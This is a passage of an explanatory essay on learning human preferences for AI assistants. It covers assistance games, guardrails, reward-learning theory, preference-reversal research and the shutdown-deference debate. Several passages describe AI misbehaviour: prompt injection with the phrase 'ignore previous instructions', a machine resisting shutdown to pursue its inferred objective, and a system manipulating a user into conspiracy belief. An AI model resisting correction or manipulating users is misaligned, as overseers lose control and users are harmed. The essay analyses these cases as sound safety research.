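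| Maya wrote, "Book me the train." | Observed communication act, which is evidence of what she wants |

The Predictor could become almost certain that Maya wants low emissions without becoming any more certain that low emissions are what matters. Her colleague wants speed, and the model can contain both wants without contradiction, but the claims "low emissions are what matters" and "speed is what matters" conflict.

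The last row matters just as much for an assistant. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to help against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" in a text that an AI will read. The system would store the instruction in its dataset as something that someone wrote, rather than obey it. But it would store Maya's request to book the train the same way. The Predictor can estimate what Maya wants and what the attacker wants equally well, so someone has to specify in the surrounding code that the assistant should carry out her requests, not the attacker's.

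Bengio and colleagues say people should also choose the harmful event H. They call this a difficult normative decision and do not resolve it. They say a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think the guardrail can work with an imperfect definition because H affects only which outputs it releases, not how the Predictor is trained. Similarly, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk of each kind of harm to accept.

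### Keeping the specification separate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio and Russell co-wrote with others, separates the world model from the safety specification that the verifier checks. The specification defines what is acceptable, which can be much easier to state than what is best. The system must also be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. For Maya's trip, a specification might require arrival by the evening before her meeting, a price within budget and a refundable ticket.

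People's wants still appear in the world model. In an example about self-driving cars, that model contains "models of humans and their preferences and objectives", while the specification is a rulebook for driving. The car should predict a pedestrian's wish to cross the road, and the rulebook determines how the car must respond. Where human behaviour is too complex to predict well, the world model can list possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then check the specification against every behaviour on the list. Maya's assistant could skip the inference about emissions if a proposed ticket met the specification regardless of what she wanted.

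Instead of writing the specification by hand, designers can learn a probability distribution over specifications from data. The paper grades specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2. This is probably the closest match for the Scientist AI's guardrail, although Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail's reasoning to be open to inspection.

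The paper suggests assistance games as one source of specifications. A specification might require an AI to be provably beneficial to the human in the game, and the world model would then have to include a choice model. The paper warns that learning rewards from people is seriously difficult, partly because most kinds of data do not single out one reward function. Even if the learning worked, the machine would infer only what benefits this human, and the designer would have supplied the rule that it must benefit them. A specification could also refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome, another unobserved quantity the world model would have to estimate. In both cases the designer has chosen which hidden facts about people count, and that choice is a bridge principle.

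The approach has continued in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. One ARIA-funded project develops proof certificates, which are efficiently checkable arguments that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper, launched the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and their assumptions, which people therefore need to audit carefully. She wants tools that help people put their goals into words, and procedures for groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and combine competing preferences. People's wants would then shape the objective mainly through discussion and review, and much less through a machine's posterior over what they want.

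In 2026 the programme turned to cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. Goals in this field are comparatively easy to state, for instance that nobody can log in without the right credentials. Success would be good evidence that AI can help prove that software meets a specification, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can write a good specification for a rule like "Never book travel that harms the traveller".

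Bengio has doubts about that second task, despite having co-authored the 2024 paper. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a foolproof specification might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a formula for harm is essentially impossible in domains that involve humans and society. The guardrail therefore uses ordinary language and accounts for uncertainty about what it means. A formal specification makes a proof possible, but the formula may leave out something people care about. The guardrail gives only an estimate, but its wording is closer to what people would use.

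### Where the objective enters

In the assistance game, θ appears in both the choice model $\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$, where it explains what Maya does, and the reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where it determines what the machine should bring about. The designers therefore assume that whatever explains Maya's choices is also what the machine should serve. If they mistake one of her habits or errors for a want, the machine will work to satisfy it.

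A Scientist AI represents what Maya wants only as an explanation of what she says and does. The guardrail acts on H and a risk threshold, both chosen by people, and a guaranteed-safe system has to meet its specification. Misreading Maya therefore does less damage, but the designers have to decide for themselves what to forbid.

Suppose Maya has measles and wants to fly. In an assistance game where only her reward counts and she gives no weight to the other passengers, the machine should book the flight. A Scientist AI could also assign a high probability to her wanting to go, and its guardrail could still block the booking if H includes infecting other people. More data about Maya would make the Predictor's estimate of her wishes more certain, but the designers would still have to decide whether to include infection in H.

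## The case that facts about people do not by themselves fix an objective

Suppose a Predictor knew everything about Maya, including every trip she will ever book and everything she will ever say about them. An assistant would still need a bridge principle to get from these facts to an objective. On the second view, more facts about Maya cannot supply that principle, because the principle determines which facts about her count.

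*Learning values, or defining them?*, an essay on whether people have a true reward function for machines to find, argues that most procedures for learning human values are presented as ways to discover such a function when they really define one. It illustrates the difference with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched space finely enough to answer this, but a probe could have looked at any given spot. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. People who argue over whether Argentina really won already know every relevant fact, and disagree only about whether the official result or the rules of the game define a win. An engineer who believes in a true reward will respond to bad results by trying to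 make the procedure converge on it, and may never ask whether the procedure was a good definition.

### When an answer reports a fact

Armstrong and colleagues offer a mathematical test to distinguish the two cases. A machine takes actions and receives observations, which together form a history $h$. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation, and the machine has a prior $\xi$ over possible environments. A reward-learning process $\rho$ is any rule that assigns probabilities $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ to reward functions once the history is complete. *Value learning* describes an early proposal of this form, made by Daniel Dewey in 2011, which gives an agent a pool of utility functions and a probability for each one given its interactions so far. The definition does not require these probabilities to be about anything, so a rule that chose a reward function by counting the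 letters in the last message would qualify.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there has to be a distribution $\eta$ over reward functions, given environments, such that for every $R$ and $h$

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

The machine uses the history only to infer which environment it is in. The bridge principle $\eta$ then assigns each environment a reward function or a probability distribution over several.

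Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Each parent would give a definite answer, and the child adopts the first answer it hears as its objective. There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the parents could give.

| What the parents would answer | Objective if the child asks the mother | Objective if the child asks the father |
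|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | Banker | Banker |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor |
| Mother "doctor", father "banker" | Doctor | Banker |
| Both "doctor" | Doctor | Doctor |

Suppose the parents are certain to agree, and the two answers are equally likely. Then only the top and bottom rows are possible. If $\eta$ assigns banking to the top row and medicine to the bottom one, the equation holds. The child can learn which of the two worlds it lives in by asking either parent, just as the householder got evidence about the rain by seeing the wet grass.

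Now suppose all four rows are equally likely. If the mother says "banker", the first two rows remain equally likely, and the child becomes certain of banking. The average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so $\eta$ must give banking probability 1 in the second row. But if the father says "doctor", the second and fourth rows remain and the child becomes certain of medicine, so $\eta$ must likewise give medicine probability 1 in the second row. It cannot do both, so no such $\eta$ exists. The child's new objective does not correspond to any fact about the two parents, even though the child has learned something true about one of them.

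The process still resembles learning in one respect. The child expects each career with probability one half whichever parent it plans to ask, so its choice of parent cannot make either career more likely in expectation. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable. Ordinary evidence works the same way, since the householder's average posterior for rain, before looking outside, equals the prior of 30 per cent. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already proposed the stricter condition that, given any fact, the expected probability of each objective must not depend on what the machine does. The child fails this test because, given that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent determines the career.

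In the last case, the child knows that the parents disagree in this way. It has nothing left to find out, yet its objective still depends on which parent it asks, so it chooses its career when it chooses whom to ask.

The child could avoid all this by deciding in advance that only the mother's answer counts. Every row would then have a single objective, and asking her would be ordinary fact-finding. But a rule that only the father's answer counts would work equally well. When the parents disagree, the child cannot work out which rule to use from their answers alone.

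An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much can depend on the rule. A simulated agent moves around a small grid, where the father is nearer than the mother. Money is worth 10 if banking is the right career, a stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is, and each move costs 0.1. With all four rows equally likely, an agent that accepts either parent's answer learns to ask the father, and its estimated average score is 5.2. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct, so the agent actually averages only 2.45, against 5.0 for one that relies on the mother. If they had treated the father's answer as correct, the same answers and moves would have given the first agent an average of 5.2 and the second 2.25.

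### What more data can change

In the equation for an uninfluenceable process, the history appears only in $P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$. With good enough data, that posterior concentrates on the true environment $\mu^*$, and the probability of each reward function approaches $P(R\mid\eta,\mu^*)$. The data never change $\eta$, so somebody has to stipulate it.

Suppose Maya flies on two trips out of three but tells colleagues that low emissions should come first. A rule that sets her assistant's objective by what she usually does gives speed, while a rule that sets it by what she says gives low emissions. Both rules can use the same perfect model of Maya, and so the same prediction of her next booking, which means that booking cannot show that either rule is wrong.

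Other rules give stranger results. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on a dispute about assistance games, uses its author as an example. If what he wants is defined by activity in his brain's reward centre, the best way to serve him might be to give him heroin. If it is defined by his behaviour, he apparently wants to write and delete articles while occasionally cursing the keyboard. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, says that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and proposes that values are mental representations encoding the brain's value function. Another candidate is what a person would want after ideal reflection. Some of these rules are surely better than others, but each is a different choice of $\eta$.

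*Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* illustrates this point with aliens who would use the same Bayesian updating as people but a different rule for finding the objective. It describes learning what people want as the easy step, since even a machine with hostile aims would learn this to fool them. The hard step is writing the rule, which may require the programmers to define in advance what a human is.

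Armstrong includes such a rule in a formula for choosing actions. Each utility function $u$ gets a weight $P(C(u)\mid w)$, the probability that $u$ is the "correct" one in world $w$. He uses the formula to describe how a machine works and does not claim that the result is morally right. By a "moral fact" he means only a fact that someone has programmed the machine to treat as relevant to its morality. The weights can stay strictly between 0 and 1 even after the machine has learned everything relevant about $w$. If the rule for Maya gave her habits a weight of 0.7 and her statements 0.3, her assistant would remain 70 per cent confident that speed was the correct objective even if it knew everything about her.

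### A prior over bridge principles

One could try treating $\eta$ as another unknown. Let the assistant give probability 0.6 to $\eta_1$, the rule that Maya's bookings count, and 0.4 to $\eta_2$, the rule that her statements count. After observing a history $h$, its posterior is

$$P(\eta_1\mid h)=\frac{0.6\,P(h\mid\eta_1)}{0.6\,P(h\mid\eta_1)+0.4\,P(h\mid\eta_2)}.$$

The posterior differs from 0.6 only if Maya's booking history is more probable under one rule than under the other. Maya books the same way whichever rule is right for her assistant, so the two likelihoods are equal and the posterior is still 0.6 after a thousand bookings.

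The assistant can learn which rule is right only if the designers assume a link between the right rule and something it can observe. They might assume that Maya has a 90 per cent chance of endorsing whichever rule is right, and otherwise endorses the other. If she says that her statements should count because she books in a hurry, the probability of $\eta_1$ drops from 0.6 to about 0.14. But the assumption that her endorsement is evidence for a rule is itself a higher-level bridge principle. Her employer pays for the tickets, so someone else might treat the employer's endorsement as the evidence instead. The designers could also put a prior on those two assumptions, but updating it would require yet another assumption.

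In a working machine, the regress ends wherever the designers stop. Whatever joint prior they choose over environments and rules, on however many levels, they can average over the rules to get

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{\eta}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\eta\mid\mu).$$

This is a single distribution over reward functions for each environment, so it is again a bridge principle, and the designers fixed it when they chose the prior. In the first version of Maya's case, the distribution gives weight 0.6 to her bookings and 0.4 to her statements. Higher levels might matter less and less, so that where the designers stopped would make little difference, but probability theory does not guarantee this.

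The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made a similar point about moral arguments, which he said often move from what "is" to what "ought" to be without explaining the step. The argument about machines does not depend on denying moral facts because, as Armstrong notes, an agent could ignore the true morality even if there were one. A moral realist would still have to build a machine that responds to moral facts.

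Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, face a related regress. *Moral uncertainty*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several proposals, which one can apply to Maya's two rules as if they were moral theories:

- **Follow the most likely theory.** The assistant books the plane, because the rule that counts her bookings has probability 0.6.
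- **Maximize expected choiceworthiness.** This also takes into account how much is at stake under each theory. If the train is worth 3 under $\eta_2$ and the plane 1 under $\eta_1$, and each is worth nothing under the other rule, the train wins by 1.2 to 0.6. The calculation assumes that the two scales are comparable.
- **Hold an imaginary parliament.** Theories get influence in proportion to their probabilities and can trade. They might agree on the plane for urgent trips and the train for the rest.

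The same probabilities can therefore lead to three different booking policies. Someone unsure which proposal is right needs another rule for handling that uncertainty. The entry lists this regress among the important problems for the view that moral uncertainty affects how we ought to act.

### Fully updated deference

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a machine's uncertainty about its objective will not keep it open to correction. His example is a machine that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence that people don't want blue paperclips.

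Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Choosing one of the two remaining products is worth 0.5 on average, and so is making half of each. The argument for expecting deference is that shutting down is better if people would then achieve more than 0.5 on their own, as judged by the right theory.

Yudkowsky adds the option of refusing to shut down, finding out which theory is right, and then acting on it. If finding out lowers the value of the outcome by $c$, this option is worth $1-c$, which is better than shutting down unless people would do almost as well without the machine. A machine that expects to learn everything it needs has as much reason to resist shutdown as one with a fixed objective.

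A mistaken target makes this worse. In the essay's joke, a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The machine was right about the colour, but $\eta$ wrongly turned a fact about people's favourite colour into a demand for paperclips, and more information about colours would not have corrected that. The machine's uncertainty about its objective was, in effect, only uncertainty about which colour to use for a fixed target.

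In an exchange that the essay reports, Russell objects that a machine could become certain of an objective as bad as coloured paperclips only if its prior ruled out everything else. He adds that if the prior excluded people's true objective but included one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility available, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replies that any rule anyone knows how to state would lead to an objective far from true human values, even after all the learning worth doing. The essay concludes that they disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could not be corrected. Russell's 99.9 per cent figure depends on a small error in the objective causing only a small loss when a powerful machine optimizes it, which Goodhart's law gives some reason to doubt.

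Russell also rejects the complaint that learning preferences merely replaces the problem of specifying them with the problem of specifying how to learn them. He argues that writing a square root algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and there is no comparable check on an objective unless people already agree on what makes one correct.

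A defender of objective uncertainty can separate the problem of a bad prior from the problem of deference. Suppose the machine's prior includes people's true objective. If the machine's beliefs are accurate and it concludes that shutting down would serve that objective worse, then the person trying to shut it down is making a mistake. If its beliefs are inaccurate, its reasoning is faulty, which could undermine almost any other safety design too. On this account, Yudkowsky's argument is really about priors that exclude the truth and the difficulty of building powerful machines with accurate beliefs.

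This defence answers the charge that uncertainty is useless, but the designers still have to do the hardest part, which is to devise a procedure that would find the right objective given unlimited data. A machine that accepts correction was appealing partly because they might not have to get this procedure right the first time. Perhaps machines are far enough from having unlimited data that an imperfect procedure will do for now, and better models of human error will arrive as the machines improve. That is a reasonable hope for a temporary measure, but it depends on the procedure improving fast enough.

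### What the designers meant

A defender of the hidden-facts view can answer the regress by pointing to the designers. They presumably meant something by "serve Maya", and what they meant is a fact about them. A machine can put a prior on that meaning and learn from their notes, their tests and their dismay at a bad booking. The designers' intentions, unlike the rules $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ considered in the abstract, affect what they write and do, so the likelihoods differ and the posterior can change. The designers then only have to stipulate that the machine should do what they meant.

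This is an improvement because it replaces a long list of instructions with one short rule. But letting the designers' meaning count, rather than Maya's or the other passengers', is still a choice. The designers may also have meant nothing definite about some cases. If none of them thought about a traveller with measles, there may be no fact about whether "serve Maya" included putting her on a plane.

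The defender can also object that every inference rests on assumptions. The householder needed a prior for rain and a likelihood for wet grass, and whether it rained is still a fact. But those assumptions can be tested by how well they predict the lawn, since someone who thinks it rains every night will find it dry on many mornings. A bad choice model would likewise show up in an assistant's predictions of Maya, but a mistake about whether to serve the wants it infers would not, because an assistant with the wrong bridge principle can predict her as well as one with the right principle.

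Armstrong and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the reduction more help. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for observations and the same average reward function after each complete history. The two therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. Write $R_B$ for the banker's reward function and $R_D$ for the doctor's. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child's process has this counterpart:

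| What the parents would answer | Reward function under the new bridge principle |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B-\tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| They disagree, either way round | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B+\tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ |
| Both "doctor" | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D-\tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first two reward functions is $R_B$, so the child should behave as it did before. The child is now learning a fact about its parents, but a very odd one. When both recommend banking, the true objective penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor, though neither parent said it should.

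The theorem therefore shows that one can redescribe the child's behaviour as fact-finding, but not that the child was looking for a fact. The theorem also applies to a chess player who can press a button before a coin toss to swap the objectives of winning and losing. Each side is equally likely to be the one the player wants to win, with or without the button, so the process is unriggable. Few people would say that pressing the button helps the player discover what it should want.

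The theorem does not cover the child who knows the parents disagree, because that child's expected objective depends on which parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable too. To make the objective purely a fact for the machine to discover, the designers would have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

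## The case that many preferences are constructed or change

The child's parents had their answers ready before the child asked, but Maya may not have hers. If her assistant asks how many extra hours she would travel to avoid a tonne of emissions, she may work out a figure on the spot, and the wording of the question may affect it. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference, and on the third view many preferences are constructed. In the assistance game, the human has a value of θ before play begins, but a real person may have no such value for a machine to infer.

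### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. Each pair had a fairly safe bet, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and a long shot, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

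Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair from which they had chosen the safe bet. If their choices and prices had come from one stored value, the chosen bet would have got the higher price. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

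Perhaps each student did have a true preference and sometimes answered carelessly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by supposing that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and makes errors at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let $a$ and $d$ be the shares of answers in which choice and price agree, on the safe bet and the long shot respectively. Let $b$ be the share in which a student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and $c$ the share with the opposite mismatch. The model then implies

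$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

The observed shares were $a=0.085$, $b=0.425$, $c=0.031$ and $d=0.459$, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. No value of $p$ satisfies the equation, because $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25.

This rules out a true preference with errors that are equally likely in both directions, but not one with a steady tendency to overprice long shots. A defender of the hidden-facts view can add that tendency to the choice model and treat the choices as showing what students really want. But someone else could instead treat the prices as accurate and the choices as mistaken, and these answers alone would not show who is right.

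No money was at stake in the first experiment. In a later one, 14 students played the bets for real on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Six of them reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In an interview transcript shared by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Somebody could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, buy that back for 400, and start again, taking 150 points from him each round. The interviewers talked to 11 students who had reversed and explained this trick to those who stuck to their answers. Nine changed some answers, three of them only after hearing about the trick. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

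Economists were sceptical of preference reversals. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), by David Grether and Charles Plott, reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted across the variations they tried, as Collins and James (2015) note. *Preference Reversals* (2010) likewise reports that paying people for their decisions changed the overall rates little in the early experiments. Repetition in a market had more effect. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) had people bid in repeated second-price auctions, and the lopsided pattern of reversals had disappeared by the fifth round. People who priced bets on their own gave answers similar to those of the bidders at first, but not by the fifth round.

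### Prices from social security numbers

The prices people put on ordinary goods can be just as easy to move as those they put on bets. In an experiment reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they gave the most they would pay for it, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

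The same students agreed on which things were better, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above a trackball and the finer wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. People's first answer is partly arbitrary, but they remember it and keep later answers consistent with it, so their answers look as if they came from a stable preference.

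One objection is that the students did not know what the products were worth and took the number as a hint. Ariely and colleagues therefore had people price an unpleasant noise they had just heard. In one experiment, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money and said whether they would hear the noise again for that amount. Those with numbers above the median then demanded $5.76 on average to hear it again, compared with $3.55 for the rest. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. The students' numbers had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

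Another experiment gave 44 students three suggested prices in turn, each with a different noise. Some saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others saw them in reverse order. For the third noise, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started at 90 asked for 63, although both had by then seen the same three prices. If the students had treated the prices as evidence, Bayesian updating would have given the same result in either order.

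Later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation and found very weak anchoring with common market goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment that used noises and also found a smaller effect. The claim that people have no idea what a keyboard is worth to them therefore looks too strong.

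Even so, the distinction between rankings and prices matters for θ. Maya surely prefers lower emissions to higher ones and a shorter trip to a longer one, and an assistant needs little inference to learn that. It is harder to learn how much longer a trip she would accept for lower emissions. In the stationery example, θ was the exchange rate between paperclips and staples, and the social security numbers seem to have changed exchange rates of this kind.

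*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* goes further and suggests that people may not know whether a familiar experience is pleasant. The title refers to Mark Twain's character, who gets his friends to pay for the chance to whitewash a fence.

People can also be wrong about what they have just chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed the swap at once in only 13 per cent of these trials, and many gave reasons for liking the face they had rejected. This "choice blindness" is a reason to distrust people's later explanations of their choices. It is weaker evidence that they had no preference to begin with, since many may have had a slight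 one and forgotten it.

### Preferences that people discover

Charles Plott, who had set out in 1979 to discredit the reversals, later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice, feedback and real incentives. They also learn how the task works, and their choices become consistent. On this account, a person's first answer is a poor measurement of a preference that already exists. The auction results fit this account, but the noise experiments do not fit it well, because the prices given by groups with different anchors did not converge after nine rounds of hearing and pricing the noises. When Ariely and colleagues let students bid against each other, bids converged within each market, but the resulting price still depended on the arbitrary number everyone in that market had seen.

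Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, argued in 2008 that studies of constructed preference overlook inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until someone tries the right product. A person who has never slept on a firm pillow can already be disposed to sleep well on one. Experimenters who want to show that people construct preferences tend to pick options that people have no strong inherent preference between, so their results may exaggerate how often people do so.

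If Plott or Simonson is right about a given preference, the preference has a fixed θ that even the person does not know. The assistive multi-armed bandit formally models this situation. A person and a robot repeatedly choose among several options, and neither knows the options' average rewards. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot decides which one the person gets. Only the person experiences the reward, so the robot must learn from the person's suggestions.

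If the person already knew the best option and only occasionally slipped, the robot could copy the most frequent suggestion and would make a finite number of mistakes on average. If the person is still learning, the same rule can keep choosing the wrong option forever. Suppose Maya takes one night train, the heating breaks, and she never suggests another. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes will conclude that she dislikes night trains. A better robot would still book a night train occasionally, but less and less often. If Maya most often suggests whatever has pleased her most on average so far, this approach makes the robot's mistakes per trip shrink towards zero.

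The reduction still works here. If the robot knows how the person learns, its best response is the solution to a POMDP whose hidden state contains θ and whatever the person has learned so far. The choice model is more complicated because Maya's suggestions depend on her experience, but there is still a θ to infer, because the pleasantness of a night train does not depend on who asks about it first, as the price people put on hearing a noise apparently can.

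### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors that hide a person's real preferences. On this view, each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, but a faulty psychological shell distorts how the person acts on them. The economist's job is then to recover those preferences by removing the distortions.

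One objection to inferring preferences by correcting for errors is that nobody has shown why good reasoning would produce consistent preferences. A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect memory, attention and logic, the customer may still find whatever is at the front more tempting, without being wrong about the cake, the fruit or anything else. Correcting errors would then leave no context-free preference between cake and fruit.

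The standard choice model in an assistance game has the same structure as the picture they criticize. It assumes that a person has a consistent θ and treats any gap between θ and behaviour as noise or bias. This is harmless when the error is obvious, as when Maya misreads an arrival time and books the wrong train. But if she takes whichever option the booking site lists first, an assistant can't call this a bias without knowing what she would choose if no option came first, and there may be no answer.

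### Causes and summaries

A model can infer a value of θ from Maya's bookings whether or not she has one. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, distinguish two things such a value could be. A latent variable may cause the observations, as temperature makes the mercury rise in several thermometers at once. Or it may only summarize them, as socioeconomic status summarizes income, education and occupation. A pay rise raises someone's status, but a rise in status does not cause the pay rise. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th observation, the simplest versions are

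$$x_i=\lambda_i\theta+\varepsilon_i \quad\text{(cause)},\qquad\qquad \theta=\sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{(summary)},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $w_i$ are weights and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If θ is a cause, adding a new question to a survey gives better evidence about it but leaves it as it was. If θ is a summary, the new question changes what θ is.

The case for hidden facts treats wants as causes of what people do, but the anchoring experiments suggest that people's answers may influence each other directly. A student who says that a bottle of wine is worth $25 will say that a better bottle is worth more, and Ariely and colleagues point out that people who remember their earlier choices can look perfectly consistent without having had any preferences beforehand. A model with a single θ would fit such answers well. The remembered answer does seem to act as a stored preference from then on,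 but the first question created it, so a different first question would have created a different preference.

Borsboom and colleagues add that a variable that accounts for differences between people need not describe anything inside each of them. This limits what one can conclude from Chajewska's database of patients, because a distribution of utilities can help predict a new patient's answers even if each patient works out those answers during the interview.

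A Predictor can use a variable that only summarizes a pattern as well as one that causes it, as long as the pattern holds. But a machine in an assistance game also tries to satisfy θ, so if θ only summarizes Maya's past bookings, the machine will give her more of what she has booked before.

### A θ that depends on context and changes

The modeller can accept almost all of this and enlarge the model. Let $c$ be the context, such as the wording of a question or the order of a list, and let θ change from one step to the next. The earlier dynamics, in which θ stayed fixed, become

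$$P\big((s',\theta'),a^H\mid(s,\theta),c,a^R\big)=T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\cdot K(\theta'\mid\theta,s,c,a^H,a^R)\cdot\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta,c).$$

The choice model now depends on the context, and $K$, which gives the probability of each next value of θ, replaces the factor that kept θ constant. After seeing the human act, the machine updates its belief to

$$b'(\theta')=\frac{\sum_{\theta}K(\theta'\mid\theta,s,c,a^H,a^R)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta,c)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\vartheta}\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\vartheta,c)\,b(\vartheta)}.$$

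After Maya's train ride, the probability that she wanted low emissions was 0.776. If people have a 10 per cent chance of switching objectives between trips, the probability that she will want low emissions next time is 0.9 × 0.776 + 0.1 × 0.224, or about 0.72. Evidence loses weight as it ages, so an assistant should give a ticket from five years ago less weight than a recent one.

This answers the third view well as far as prediction is concerned. The model can include the social security number in $c$ and forecast a higher price for the keyboard, without assuming that the student had a price in mind. It can also represent a reversal by including whether the experimenter asked for a choice or a price. A good enough world model could in principle learn the causes of constructed preferences.

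However, $K$ also depends on the machine's own actions. In the formulation by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant could not influence what the human would want later. A real assistant can, because it talks to people and chooses what they see, so someone has to decide which value of θ counts.

### Which θ should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assuming all the dynamics are known, so nothing is left to infer. In their model, θ is a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. Every reward function can evaluate every action, including those taken while the person is in a different state.

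In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob values exposure at −100 and inaction at 10, while Bob the believer values exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. Suppose Bob starts out ordinary, the system acts three times, and each action is scored by the preferences Bob has when the system takes it. Exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing every time earns only 30. The system should therefore make him a believer, even though he is strongly opposed to this at the start.

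Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best action for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Expose him | The system gains by making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Expose him | Nothing he wanted earlier counts |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
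| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Do nothing | The system cannot aim to improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, provided the system leaves its development unchanged | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Clickbait pays off in one step |
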